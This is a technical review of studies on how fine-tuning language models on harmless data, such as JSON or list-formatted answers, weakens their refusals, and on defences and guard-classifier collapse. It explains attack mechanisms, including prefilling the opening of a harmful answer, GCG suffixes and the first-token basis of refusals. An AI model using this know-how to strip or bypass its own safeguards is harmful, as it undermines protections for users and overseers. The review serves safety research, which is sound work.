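ProMoT greatly reduced the damage in every format. In Llama-2, attack success after JSON training was 3.6% with ProMoT and 22.7% with ordinary training. The next table shows the results for Llama-3.1 trained on prose. Similarity is a Sentence-BERT score of how close in meaning the model's answers on the how-to task are to the reference answers.

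| Training on prose | Learning rate | Attack success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.0% | 0.863 |
| Ordinary | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 45.1% | 0.886 |
| ProMoT | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 0.875 |
| ProMoT | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.6% | 0.881 |
| ProMoT | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.2% | 0.894 |
| ProMoT | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 23.5% | 0.893 |
| ProMoT | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.5% | 0.893 |

At the lowest learning rate, the ProMoT model may have stayed safe partly because it learned less. That can't be the whole explanation, because at 2 × 10⁻⁴ it scored higher on the task than the ordinary model and still had a much lower attack success rate. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, most of the protection was gone. Okuda and Tsuruoka report no ordinary fine-tuning run at that rate, so ProMoT might still have helped a little.

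These results show that ProMoT can protect refusals, but they don't isolate the effect of format. The method worked well even on prose, which has hardly any structure to remove. Okuda and Tsuruoka suggest that the soft prompt also learned vocabulary and sentence length. If so, "format" here includes almost everything except meaning. Wang and colleagues had already warned that the soft prompt isn't guaranteed to learn only the format.

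Removing the soft prompt also makes the test inputs different from the training inputs, and this difference alone might preserve refusals. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that models became much less safe on inputs laid out like their training data but stayed safe when the layout differed. A useful control would be to train with a soft prompt of random vectors and then remove it. If the model still refused, the output format would not be the explanation.

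ProMoT wouldn't be much use to the team that wants JSON from its invoices, because the model stops producing the format once the soft prompt is removed. The ProMoT model scored 0.135 for word overlap with the JSON reference answers, close to the original model's 0.128 and well below the 0.247 from ordinary training. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the soft prompt for tasks that share the trained format, but Okuda and Tsuruoka don't report attack success rates with it in place.

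### Replications and counter-examples

The closest thing to a replication predates the Tokyo experiments. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions rephrased in several styles, such as "Create a list to ..." and "Write a poem to ...". They then tested it on 2,134 harmful requests in each style, with three runs and GPT-4o as the judge. Training on lists raised attack success the most overall, including on requests in other styles. For both lists and poems, attack success rose sharply when the request matched the style of the training data.

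This supports the finding about lists, but it's a less controlled test of format. GPT-4o wrote a new answer for each style, so the content changed too, and the instructions explicitly asked for the style.

A second experiment by Xiao and colleagues counts against the idea that stricter formats do more damage. They trained three models on 10,000 examples in each of six styles, and measured how many percentage points attack success changed on harmful requests in the same style.

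| Training style | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal document | +70.5 | +56.7 | +43.7 |
| Poem | +29.1 | +39.4 | +28.2 |
| News story | +39.7 | +34.2 | +1.6 |
| List | +26.9 | +28.0 | +7.5 |
| Code | +11.4 | +36.0 | +2.9 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | +13.2 | +16.0 |

Poems did more damage than code in all three models, and legal documents did the most, even though code has the strictest syntax of the six formats. Okuda and Tsuruoka name code, alongside JSON, as a highly formal format. The comparison is imperfect because a harmful request may be easier to satisfy as a legal document than as a code function. Still, these results make it hard to rank formats by risk from their syntax alone.

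Fine-tuning on some narrow formats did not measurably increase harmful answers. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on seven datasets of true/false questions, multiple-choice questions, sentence completion and maths. With the usual prompts and answers for each dataset, the model still gave harmful answers to 0% of one set of harmful instructions. On a separate set of harmful questions, the rate of harmful answers fell below the original 19% for every dataset.

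In experiments by Eiras and colleagues, training on looser, more conversational answers weakened safety more. When they trained GPT-3.5 on a test of physical common sense in its usual form, it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the harmful instructions. When they trained it on the same questions recast as instructions with fully written answers, the rate was 29.4%. We'd expect the opposite if rigid formats were the main danger.

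A model can have a harmfulness rate of zero without refusing harmful requests. If it replied "True" to a request for bomb-making instructions, it would count as safe. This objection is weaker for maths, where the training answers were full worked solutions and the rate was still 0%. He and colleagues, using the same base model and harmful instructions from the same source, got 41.0% after training on 100 questions from the same maths dataset. They made five passes in small batches and used a different judge, whereas Eiras and colleagues made one pass over all 7,473 questions. He and colleagues also found much less damage with larger batches, so the training recipe may explain more of the disagreement than the format does.

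More recently, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) implies a smaller role for format. It reports that ordinary harmless data largely preserved refusals in the Llama and Qwen models tested, and argues that serious damage comes from training a model to answer harmless questions it would initially have refused. If so, switching the answers to ordinary how-to questions from prose to JSON shouldn't matter much, because a model has no reason to refuse those questions. That would leave the 27-point gap in the Tokyo results unexplained.

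### Trained, requested and enforced formats

A developer can get JSON out of a model in three ways, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

| Method | What it changes | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The model's weights | Potentially every input |
| Requested | The prompt | Only prompts that ask for the format |
| Enforced | The tokens the model may choose from | Only outputs generated under the restriction |

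Okuda and Tsuruoka studied an unusually strong case of a format learned in training. Their instructions were identical for all three formats, so the model had to learn to write JSON without being asked. The invoice team's prompts would probably ask for JSON, so its model might learn to use the format only on request. That could do less damage, but the Tokyo experiments didn't test it. Training can also teach a much shorter format, such as a safety classifier's one-word verdict, where the main worry is that the classifier will miss attacks.

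Requesting a format can change a model's behaviour without any training. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that answers became less varied when ordinary prompts included an added sentence asking for JSON, XML or another simple format. Xiao and colleagues, who did no fine-tuning of their own, found that 32 of 36 models complied more often with a harmful request such as "create a list of chemical warfare agents" than with the bare phrase "chemical warfare agents". Part of this difference may arise because the bare phrase doesn't ask for anything in particular, so the comparison doesn't show how much the list format contributed.

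To enforce an output format, the provider turns the required structure into a grammar, and at each step of generation the software rules out any token that would break it, as *ExtractBench* (2026) explains. Two studies compared enforcing JSON with asking for it in the prompt, and they disagree about which lowers accuracy more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON barely affected accuracy on GSM8K, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o solved 51% of a set of hard maths problems with the provider's JSON mode switched on, but only 40% when the prompt asked for JSON. These results concern accuracy, so they don't show which method is safer.

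Enforcing an output format can prevent a model from refusing. With *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI promises that answers will always fit the developer's structure, but a structure with only invoice fields has no place for "I can't help with that". *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes OpenAI's solution, which is to return refusals in a separate field that the developer's software can detect. A team that enforces its own grammar on an open model may have to add a similar option itself. Otherwise, the model could be unable to refuse even if fine-tuning had left its tendency to refuse intact.

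## Why would training that never mentions safety change refusals, and what prevents it?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals because safety training seems to work largely by changing how a model begins its answers, and ordinary training easily changes those beginnings. The fine-tuned model usually still recognises a harmful request. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why it fails to refuse, which overlap more than they conflict. Several remedies that take little extra work are effective on plainly worded requests, but some purpose-built defences have made models less safe when the training data were harmless.

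### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then made the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training, start every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Even a model without safety training usually continues a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed just by making the opening likely.

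To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they compared each chat model with its base model at every position in a set of harmful answers. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to the next token v. It is zero when the two models agree. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer themselves, the chat models' attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

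Fine-tuning changes the same positions most, the first few tokens of a response. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradients were largest at those tokens, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Extending this result to harmless data is an inference, but a helpful answer to a harmless question doesn't start with an apology either, so training on it could also push the opening away from refusal.

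Training that never mentions safety could change refusals by, for example, teaching a model to begin its answers with "{". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model gives "{" a probability of 0.0001 as the first token, both for invoices and for harmful requests. On an invoice, this token adds 9.2 to the loss, as much as 87 later tokens that the model already gives a probability of 0.9, so training strongly raises its probability. A token's probability is proportional to eᶻ, where z is the model's score for it, and making "{" 99% likely on invoices requires raising its score by about 13.8.

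The effect on refusals depends on how much of that increase carries over to harmful requests. If the other scores stay the same, the model opens its answer to a harmful request with "{" 1.5% of the time when 5 points carry over and 69% of the time when 10 points do. A modest difference in training could therefore determine whether a model still refuses or mostly doesn't, which may be one reason results vary so much between studies. If the training prompts ask for JSON, less of the increase should carry over, because the model can learn to use "{" only on request.

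The model's safety training barely covered what to write after a "{". The model could still write a refusal inside an error field, but the invoices contain no example of one. In the Tokyo experiments, every JSON answer continued with a field called "procedure", which leads naturally to a list of steps. A field called "invoice_number" would more likely lead to nonsense, so the model would stop refusing without becoming very dangerous.

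This explanation fits He and colleagues' finding that rewriting answers as lists, sometimes just by adding "1." at the start, made harmless data much more damaging. It fits less well with Eiras and colleagues' maths training, which taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to start with a worked solution but left its harmfulness rate at 0%.

One remedy is to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of its response. Qi and colleagues propose a training loss that does this, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) tested constrained training of this kind on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After training on 300 harmful examples, attack success was 96–97% with ordinary training and 4–14% with the constraint. The constraint may not suit the JSON team, though, if the team needs to change the first token.

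Other remedies act while the model generates its answer. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes two that protect only the first two or the first five tokens, but notes that such methods often need manual tuning and behave inconsistently on borderline requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) replaces the refusal opening with a written assessment and a decision field that controls the rest of the answer. It is meant to defend against attacks spread over several turns, but the decision field would also give a model that outputs JSON a place to refuse.

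### Data that resembles harmful or safety data

He and colleagues found that the most damaging harmless examples resembled harmful data and were often lists. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues looked for damaging examples without comparing them with harmful data. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the model's internal representations, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list questions. This raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 56.3%, while training on the 100 examples closest to harmful data raised it to 40.7%. On Dolly, the rates were 68.7% for the list questions and 52.3% for the examples closest to harmful data.

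Hsiung and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from overfitting to very similar examples, and that lists are only one case. Their experiment can't establish that, because lists dominated the clusters they chose. Training on an equally tight cluster of, say, coding questions would be a better test.

Their main experiment varied a different similarity, the one between the fine-tuning data and the examples that originally taught the model to refuse. Companies rarely publish those examples, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own chat models. They trained Llama-2 base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus one of three sets of refusals: those most similar to the later task, those least similar to it, or a random selection. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

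| Model, later task and number of refusals | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca, 5,000 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, Alpaca, 1,000 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B, SAMSum, 5,000 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B, SAMSum, 1,000 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca, 5,000 | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca, 1,000 | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| 13B, SAMSum, 5,000 | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
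| 13B, SAMSum, 1,000 | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

Training on the least similar refusals produced the safest model in all eight rows, which is decent evidence that resemblance matters, but the effect is fairly small. With roughly 300 test requests, the margin of error on a difference is about 8 points, which is larger than any gap between the first and last columns for the 7B model. Part of the 13B model's gap existed before fine-tuning, when the models trained on similar refusals already gave harmful answers 5 to 6 points more often on average. The number of refusals mattered more. When the 7B model had learned from all 7,700 refusals, its harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3%.

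The suggested remedy is to start from a model whose safety data don't resemble the data for the new task. With 5,000 refusals, this barely lowered the 7B model's score on a test of general helpfulness, which was 6.8 out of 10 with the least similar refusals and 6.9 with the most similar. But choosing such a model requires access to its safety data, which a team fine-tuning someone else's open model usually doesn't have.

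Teams can more easily remove risky examples from their own data, but this gives only partial protection. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. Attack success rose from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% after training on random examples. When they ranked the examples by a second method, the supposedly safest ones did more damage than random ones in one of three models. Resemblance to harmful data may therefore worsen the damage, but it isn't necessary for it.

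Training meant to reduce over-refusal is also worth checking carefully. It teaches a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse, and *Safety Offset Learning* links this to serious damage.

### The route from recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues also report one of the largest losses of safety from harmless data. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, which cut its attack success rate on direct harmful requests to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate to 66.96%. With 5,000 examples it was 67.88%, a difference of only about three requests.

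Their explanation is that the model still recognises harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. The best evidence comes from measuring, after each layer, how strongly the model favours different first words for its answer. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words rose through the layers, but the score for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and went higher. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry", without retraining, cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

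Other work also finds that recognition of harm survives. Goel and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could predict harmful behaviour from a model's internal state before the model wrote anything. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of recognition remain well into a harmful answer and become clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn.

The evidence that the fault lies in the last layers is weaker. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to changes in each block of weights, using the Fisher matrix

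F = average of g gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of F, moving the weights a small distance a in the most sensitive direction changes behaviour by about ½λa². After training on 100 harmless examples, λ for refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, while λ for science questions rose only about 1.2-fold.

That increase may result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. When a model is almost certain to refuse, the gradient g is close to zero, and so is λ. Anything that makes refusals less likely will tend to raise both.

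In another test, the researchers copied the final layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the first word of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause. But copying that output should restore most of the preference even if the damage occurred much earlier in the model, because the first word depends almost entirely on it.

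The training settings also explain much of the change in refusals. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the extra safety training. MMLU is the broad knowledge test used earlier, with four options per question.

| Training on Alpaca | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
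| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training all the weights on 5,000 examples left the model barely better than guessing on MMLU, so few developers would want to use it. Attack success may have levelled off partly because the model had also become worse at giving harmful answers. But general damage doesn't fully explain the rise in attack success, because training all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on 100 examples raised it from 7.3% to 63.6%, while MMLU fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

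LoRA was safer and less damaging to general ability, so it's a good default. But it still left attack success at 44.8% after 5,000 examples, whereas Pandey and colleagues saw almost no change when they used LoRA to train the same model on all of Alpaca. Pandey and colleagues stopped training when the loss reached a set value, while Guo and colleagues made five passes through the data. LoRA may therefore offer little protection if training goes on too long.

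Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. It cut attack success in Qwen from 63.6% to 32.7% after 100 training examples, but gave no benefit after 5,000.

Surprisingly few safety examples were enough to repair the damage afterwards. Ten brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Most benchmark scores barely changed, but accuracy on yes/no reading questions fell by 10.6 points in one Llama model and 13.0 in one Qwen model. These benchmarks also can't rule out that the repaired models refuse too much, which seems a real risk after training on only refusals.

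### Drift in the weights

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights throughout training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They made one copy of a model harmful by training it on harmful answers, and another safer by training it to prefer safe answers. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gave a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. At each step t of ordinary fine-tuning, they measured how far the weights θ had moved along a direction V:

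p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

In three Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca or Dolly, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The loss of safety was often delayed. During Qwen3-8B's training on 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights first moved quickly, by about 6 units, while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A test early in training could therefore miss most of the damage.

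The name "danger direction" may be too strong, because some of the movement along it may simply reflect learning to imitate answers. Ordinary fine-tuning and the training that defined this direction both taught the model to imitate answers, while the safety direction came from a different method, DPO. Measuring movement along a third direction, defined by training on another harmless dataset, would show how much of the movement comes from imitation.

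The idea does produce useful predictions. Wang and colleagues scored each training example by how much more it pushed the weights along the danger direction than along the safety direction, and trained separate models on groups of 1,000 examples with similar scores. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly, attack success was 79.8%, 57.3%, 37.5%, 5.3% and 4.7%, from the highest-scoring group to the lowest. Across models, datasets and two versions of the danger direction, attack success fell at every step in 10 of 12 cases. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also correctly ranked the groups for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

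A team could use these scores to drop its riskiest examples, but it would first have to train a harmful copy of the model. The comparison also measures only safety, so removing high-scoring examples could hurt performance on the task if they are also the ones that teach it best. Raw gradients also tend to give short answers higher scores. Wang and colleagues rescaled the updates to correct for this, and without the correction the ranking no longer predicted the damage. Anyone scoring a dataset of one-word verdicts would need to watch for this bias.

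### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Some remedies don't depend on knowing which explanation is right. For three of them, the next table compares the same task with and without the remedy. The models, tests and judges differ between rows, so the table doesn't show which remedy is best.

| Remedy | Training task | Attack success | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompt in use but not in training (*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*) | GSM8K maths | 18.1% → 1.1% | 33.5% → 30.0% correct |
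| 3% safety examples (Hsiung and colleagues) | SAMSum summaries | 29.7% → 2.7% | 51.0% → 51.2% word overlap |
| 3% safety examples (Hsiung and colleagues) | Alpaca | 32.3% → 21.7% | 5.96 → 5.66 out of 10 |
| 10% safety examples in the task's format (Eiras and colleagues) | Physical common sense | 0.2% → 0% | 86.9% → 89.1% correct |

The remedy in the first row changes the template, the fixed text that surrounds the user's input. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and then gave it 400 direct harmful requests. They recommend training without a safety prompt, such as an instruction to be helpful "while being safe", and adding one when deploying the model, although the usual advice is to use the same template for both.

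Attack success was higher when the safety prompt was used in both training and testing (18.1%) than when it was used in neither (11.0%). Lyu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrites the model's behaviour under the training template, and that with a different template at test time, the model can keep its new skill and still follow the safety instructions.

The loss in accuracy depends on the templates. It was 3.5 points in the table, but a model trained with the Alpaca template fell from 33.1% to 21.8% on GSM8K when the researchers switched it to the safety prompt. A different prompt, with safety reminders before and after the user's question, did better. With this prompt, a model trained on the plain template had 31.3% accuracy and an attack success rate of only 0.2%.

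Protection against direct requests doesn't guarantee the same protection against engineered attacks. With the safety prompt in place, attacks using GCG, an automated suffix search, succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning and 15% of the time after fine-tuning without the prompt. This was a clear loss of robustness, though the success rate was still much lower than the 36.7% for a model trained and used with the plain template.

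### Adding safety examples

A safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Eiras and colleagues had another language model rewrite such examples to match the format and style of the task data. The JSON team's safety examples would then have harmful requests laid out like its usual inputs and refusals written as valid JSON. This addresses the "{" problem directly, because the model learns a refusal that also begins with "{".

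Their tests on ordinary data couldn't show much benefit, since attack success was already close to zero. They got a better test from data they had altered to weaken refusals while still looking harmless. In GPT-3.5, one such dataset raised attack success to 56.0%. Adding ordinary safety examples lowered it to 23.9%, and adding safety examples in the task's format lowered it to 0%. Accuracy was 83.9% without safety examples, 85.3% with ordinary ones and 84.7% with ones in the task's format. On another altered dataset, ordinary safety examples raised Llama-2's attack success from 7.5% to 27.9%, while examples in the task's format reduced it to 0%.

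Matching examples also tended to cause more over-refusal than ordinary ones. The models still refused fewer harmless questions than the original Llama-2, but the original refused 78% of them.

It's also hard for safety examples to cover every kind of harmful request. Lyu and colleagues found that the examples cut attack success almost to zero on requests written in a similar style, but had far less effect on 100 harmful requests that started out like maths problems. The original model resisted almost all of these, but many succeeded after training on GSM8K, even with safety examples in the data. Changing the template helped more, so a team may want to use both remedies.

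A secret trigger phrase can strengthen the effect of safety examples but also make the model less helpful. The developer includes the phrase in a few safety examples, then adds it to every prompt once the model is in use. When Hsiung and colleagues tried this with Alpaca, the harmfulness rate was 3.7%, compared with 21.7% in the table, but the helpfulness score fell to 5.26. Teams without suitable safety examples can generate them. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that adding generated examples greatly reduced the loss of safety from fine-tuning on GSM8K and other tasks, with minimal loss of task accuracy.

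### Penalties and defences that backfire

Another approach is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A fixed penalty has to be strong enough to stop harmful changes but weak enough to let the model learn its task. Goel and colleagues vary it during training. Their loss is

L = (1 − β) L_task + β L_KL

where L_task is the usual training loss and L_KL is the divergence from the original model. The weight of the penalty depends on a risk estimate s between 0 and 1:

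β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) s

The estimate comes either from the model's internal state before it answers or from another language model that judges its answers. After training on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 2–9% of the time in the five models with the penalty, and 96–97% of the time without it.

It's less clear how much an adaptive penalty helps when the training data is harmless. An invoice should get a risk estimate near zero, so β stays near its minimum and the training is close to ordinary fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues report that their method preserved safety on harmless data too, with competitive performance on Alpaca and GSM8K. But if the damage comes from examples that look entirely safe, a detector of harmful requests doesn't measure what causes it.

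*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) shows how badly fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. It compares several defences using medical and financial data. Before fine-tuning, attacks on the model succeeded 4.5% of the time.

| Defence during training | Medical data | Financial data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 81.0% |
| Vaccine | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
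| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| SAFT with RepAnchor | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Vaccine made the model less safe on both datasets, and SAP and RepNoise each did so on one. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during training, in a direction given by the task loss. According to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, this pushes the representations towards harmful behaviour when the data contain no harmful examples. SAP relies on a probe trained to detect harmful examples, which never activates on harmless data, so SAP's adjustments become arbitrary. EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier learning, helped slightly on both datasets.

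Tests on partly harmful data support this account of Vaccine. *Safety Anchor* (2026), which proposes a different defence despite the similar name, tested Vaccine on training data in which 5–30% of the examples were harmful. Vaccine lowered the average harmfulness score slightly, from 69.0% to 62.8%, but also lowered task accuracy by 2.6 points. The evidence on SAP is more mixed. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025), which introduced SAP, reports that it improved safety on harmless data, so its effect may depend on the dataset or the model.

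The paper's method, SAFT, repeatedly searches for the small disturbance that would move the model furthest from a frozen, safe copy, and trains the model to stay close to that copy despite the disturbance. An additional penalty, RepAnchor, limits changes in the most vulnerable layers. A model trained with both solved 78% of coding problems at the first attempt, compared with 72% after ordinary fine-tuning, so the combination does not seem to reduce task performance. An independent test would be valuable because these are the developers' own results, and an 81% attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmless financial data is unusually high.

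### A lower learning rate

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest remedy, but few researchers have tested it by itself. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that a higher rate generally made Llama-2 more harmful. Wang and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to track the weights smoothly, then raised it tenfold in their tests of individual examples to get a stronger loss of safety. That suggests they expected the rate to matter, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

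With a lower rate, the model may learn less of its task, although this doesn't always happen. In the Tokyo experiments with ProMoT, each lower rate made the model safer, and only the two lowest of the five reduced task performance. A team could therefore try several rates and keep the lowest one at which the model still performs well enough on the task.

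## When does a fine-tuned classifier give the same answer to everything?

A fine-tuned classifier gives the same answer to everything when it has learned how common each label is but not how to tell the inputs apart. This failure, called majority-class collapse, is most likely when one label dominates the training data, the learning rate is too high or a training run fails by chance. A collapsed classifier can look perfectly robust because no attack can change an answer that doesn't depend on the input. Guard models, which label another system's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, can also stop giving verdicts at all, a separate failure that needs a different remedy.

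### Why a constant answer can minimise the loss

Suppose a training set has 90 safe prompts and 10 unsafe ones, and the model finds nothing in the text that separates them. The best it can do is give every prompt the same probability q of being safe. If π is the share of safe prompts, the average loss is

L(q) = −π log q − (1 − π) log(1 − q)

The slope of this loss is −π/q + (1 − π)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = π. The model's loss is therefore lowest when it gives every prompt a 90% probability of being safe. That loss is about 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.470 at q = 0.99. The scoring program normally takes the more probable label, so the verdict is always "safe", which gives 90% accuracy and 50% balanced accuracy.

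A model can also give the same answer to everything after learning something useful. Suppose 20 of the 100 prompts mention weapons and 8 of those are unsafe, while only 2 of the other 80 are. A model that learns only these rates will give each weapons prompt a 40% chance of being unsafe and each of the rest a 2.5% chance. Its loss falls to 0.228, but it still labels every prompt "safe" because neither probability reaches 50%. Flagging everything above 30% would catch 8 of the 10 unsafe prompts and wrongly flag 12 of the 90 safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83%. It's worth checking the probabilities before retraining a classifier that seems to have collapsed.

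### How collapse can look like robustness

Khan and P measured most attacks on Laya only on items it had answered correctly before the attack. This makes sense because an attack can't spoil an answer that was already wrong, but it gives a collapsed classifier a perfect score. The table compares two constant classifiers with the weapons classifier above, whose 20% attack success rate is invented.

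| Classifier | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged | Attack success on items it had right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flags weapons prompts | 80% | 13% | 20% | 83% |

If the weapons classifier were the control fine-tune, either constant classifier would show a robustness transfer of −20 points, which would look like a large gain. Testing only on jailbreaks would make "always unsafe" look even better, because it catches all of them. The small classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained had high rates of over-refusal, so they partly behaved like "always unsafe".

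### Imbalance, learning rates and unlucky seeds

Label imbalance makes a classifier more likely to collapse into giving a single answer, and makes the collapse harder to notice. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) trained classifiers to predict income brackets from text embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text. In the most imbalanced data, models that always predicted the same class appeared to be among the best by accuracy. Other models had not collapsed, but their accuracy was close to what always predicting one class would give. Confusion matrices, which count each kind of right and wrong answer, distinguished the two groups.

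Collapse also happens when the classes are nearly balanced. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) studied BERT, an older language model designed to read text, not write it. They called a run failed if its final accuracy was no better than always giving the most common answer. In one of their tasks, RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and always giving the more common answer scores 53%. With the usual recipe, accuracy averaged 50.9% over 25 random seeds. An average below 53% suggests that some runs settled on the rarer answer, which is easy when the two are almost equally common.

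In the failed runs, the training loss stayed near 0.693, the value for a 50/50 guess. Gradients in the lower layers almost vanished, so training mostly changed the top layers. Mosbach and colleagues also tested whether small datasets cause these failures, as is often claimed. Many more runs failed when they cut three larger datasets to 1,000 examples, but almost all the failures disappeared when they trained on the smaller sets for as many steps as on the full data.

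Their remedy was to train for 20 epochs instead of three and to restore a missing part of the Adam optimiser called bias correction. At step t, it multiplies the learning rate by

√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

With the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam's bias correction multiplies the learning rate by about 0.15 at step 10 and by a factor approaching 1 later, so the first updates are much smaller than they would be without it. Average accuracy on RTE rose to 67.3%, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.5 to 2.7 points.

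Larger language models trained with LoRA can collapse too. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) trained models to spot dishonest agents in discussions about chess. Four of ten training runs collapsed, including both runs of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the largest tested. In the collapsed runs, validation accuracy equaled the share of honest agents, about 75%, at every checkpoint, and the models never identified an imposter. The four runs came from two configurations, each trained in two settings, so they aren't independent failures.

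The paper suggests that the LoRA adapter, with 0.25% of the DeepSeek model's weights, may have been too small to change the model's behaviour. That seems doubtful, since 0.25% of 8 billion is about 20 million weights, and Morris and colleagues substantially changed a model's maths performance with only 13. A learning rate that was too high, or transcripts with too little evidence of dishonesty, would also produce the same flat accuracy.

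With noisy labels, the outcome can also depend on the random seed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on a classification task after flipping 40% of the labels. Performance didn't drop with one seed, fell by 11% with another, and collapsed entirely with a third. If the classes are balanced and the flips are random, a model that learns the true rule perfectly has a loss of 0.673, only 0.020 below that of a constant guess, so a collapsed model can reduce its loss very little by learning the rule.

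Choosing the learning rate on separate development data seems to prevent many collapses. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) trained comparison models with LoRA and full fine-tuning on only 64 or 128 labelled examples. For each seed, the researchers kept the learning rate and checkpoint with the best development accuracy, and no seed stayed collapsed. When labels are heavily imbalanced, selecting by accuracy could favour a collapsed model, so balanced accuracy is a better measure.

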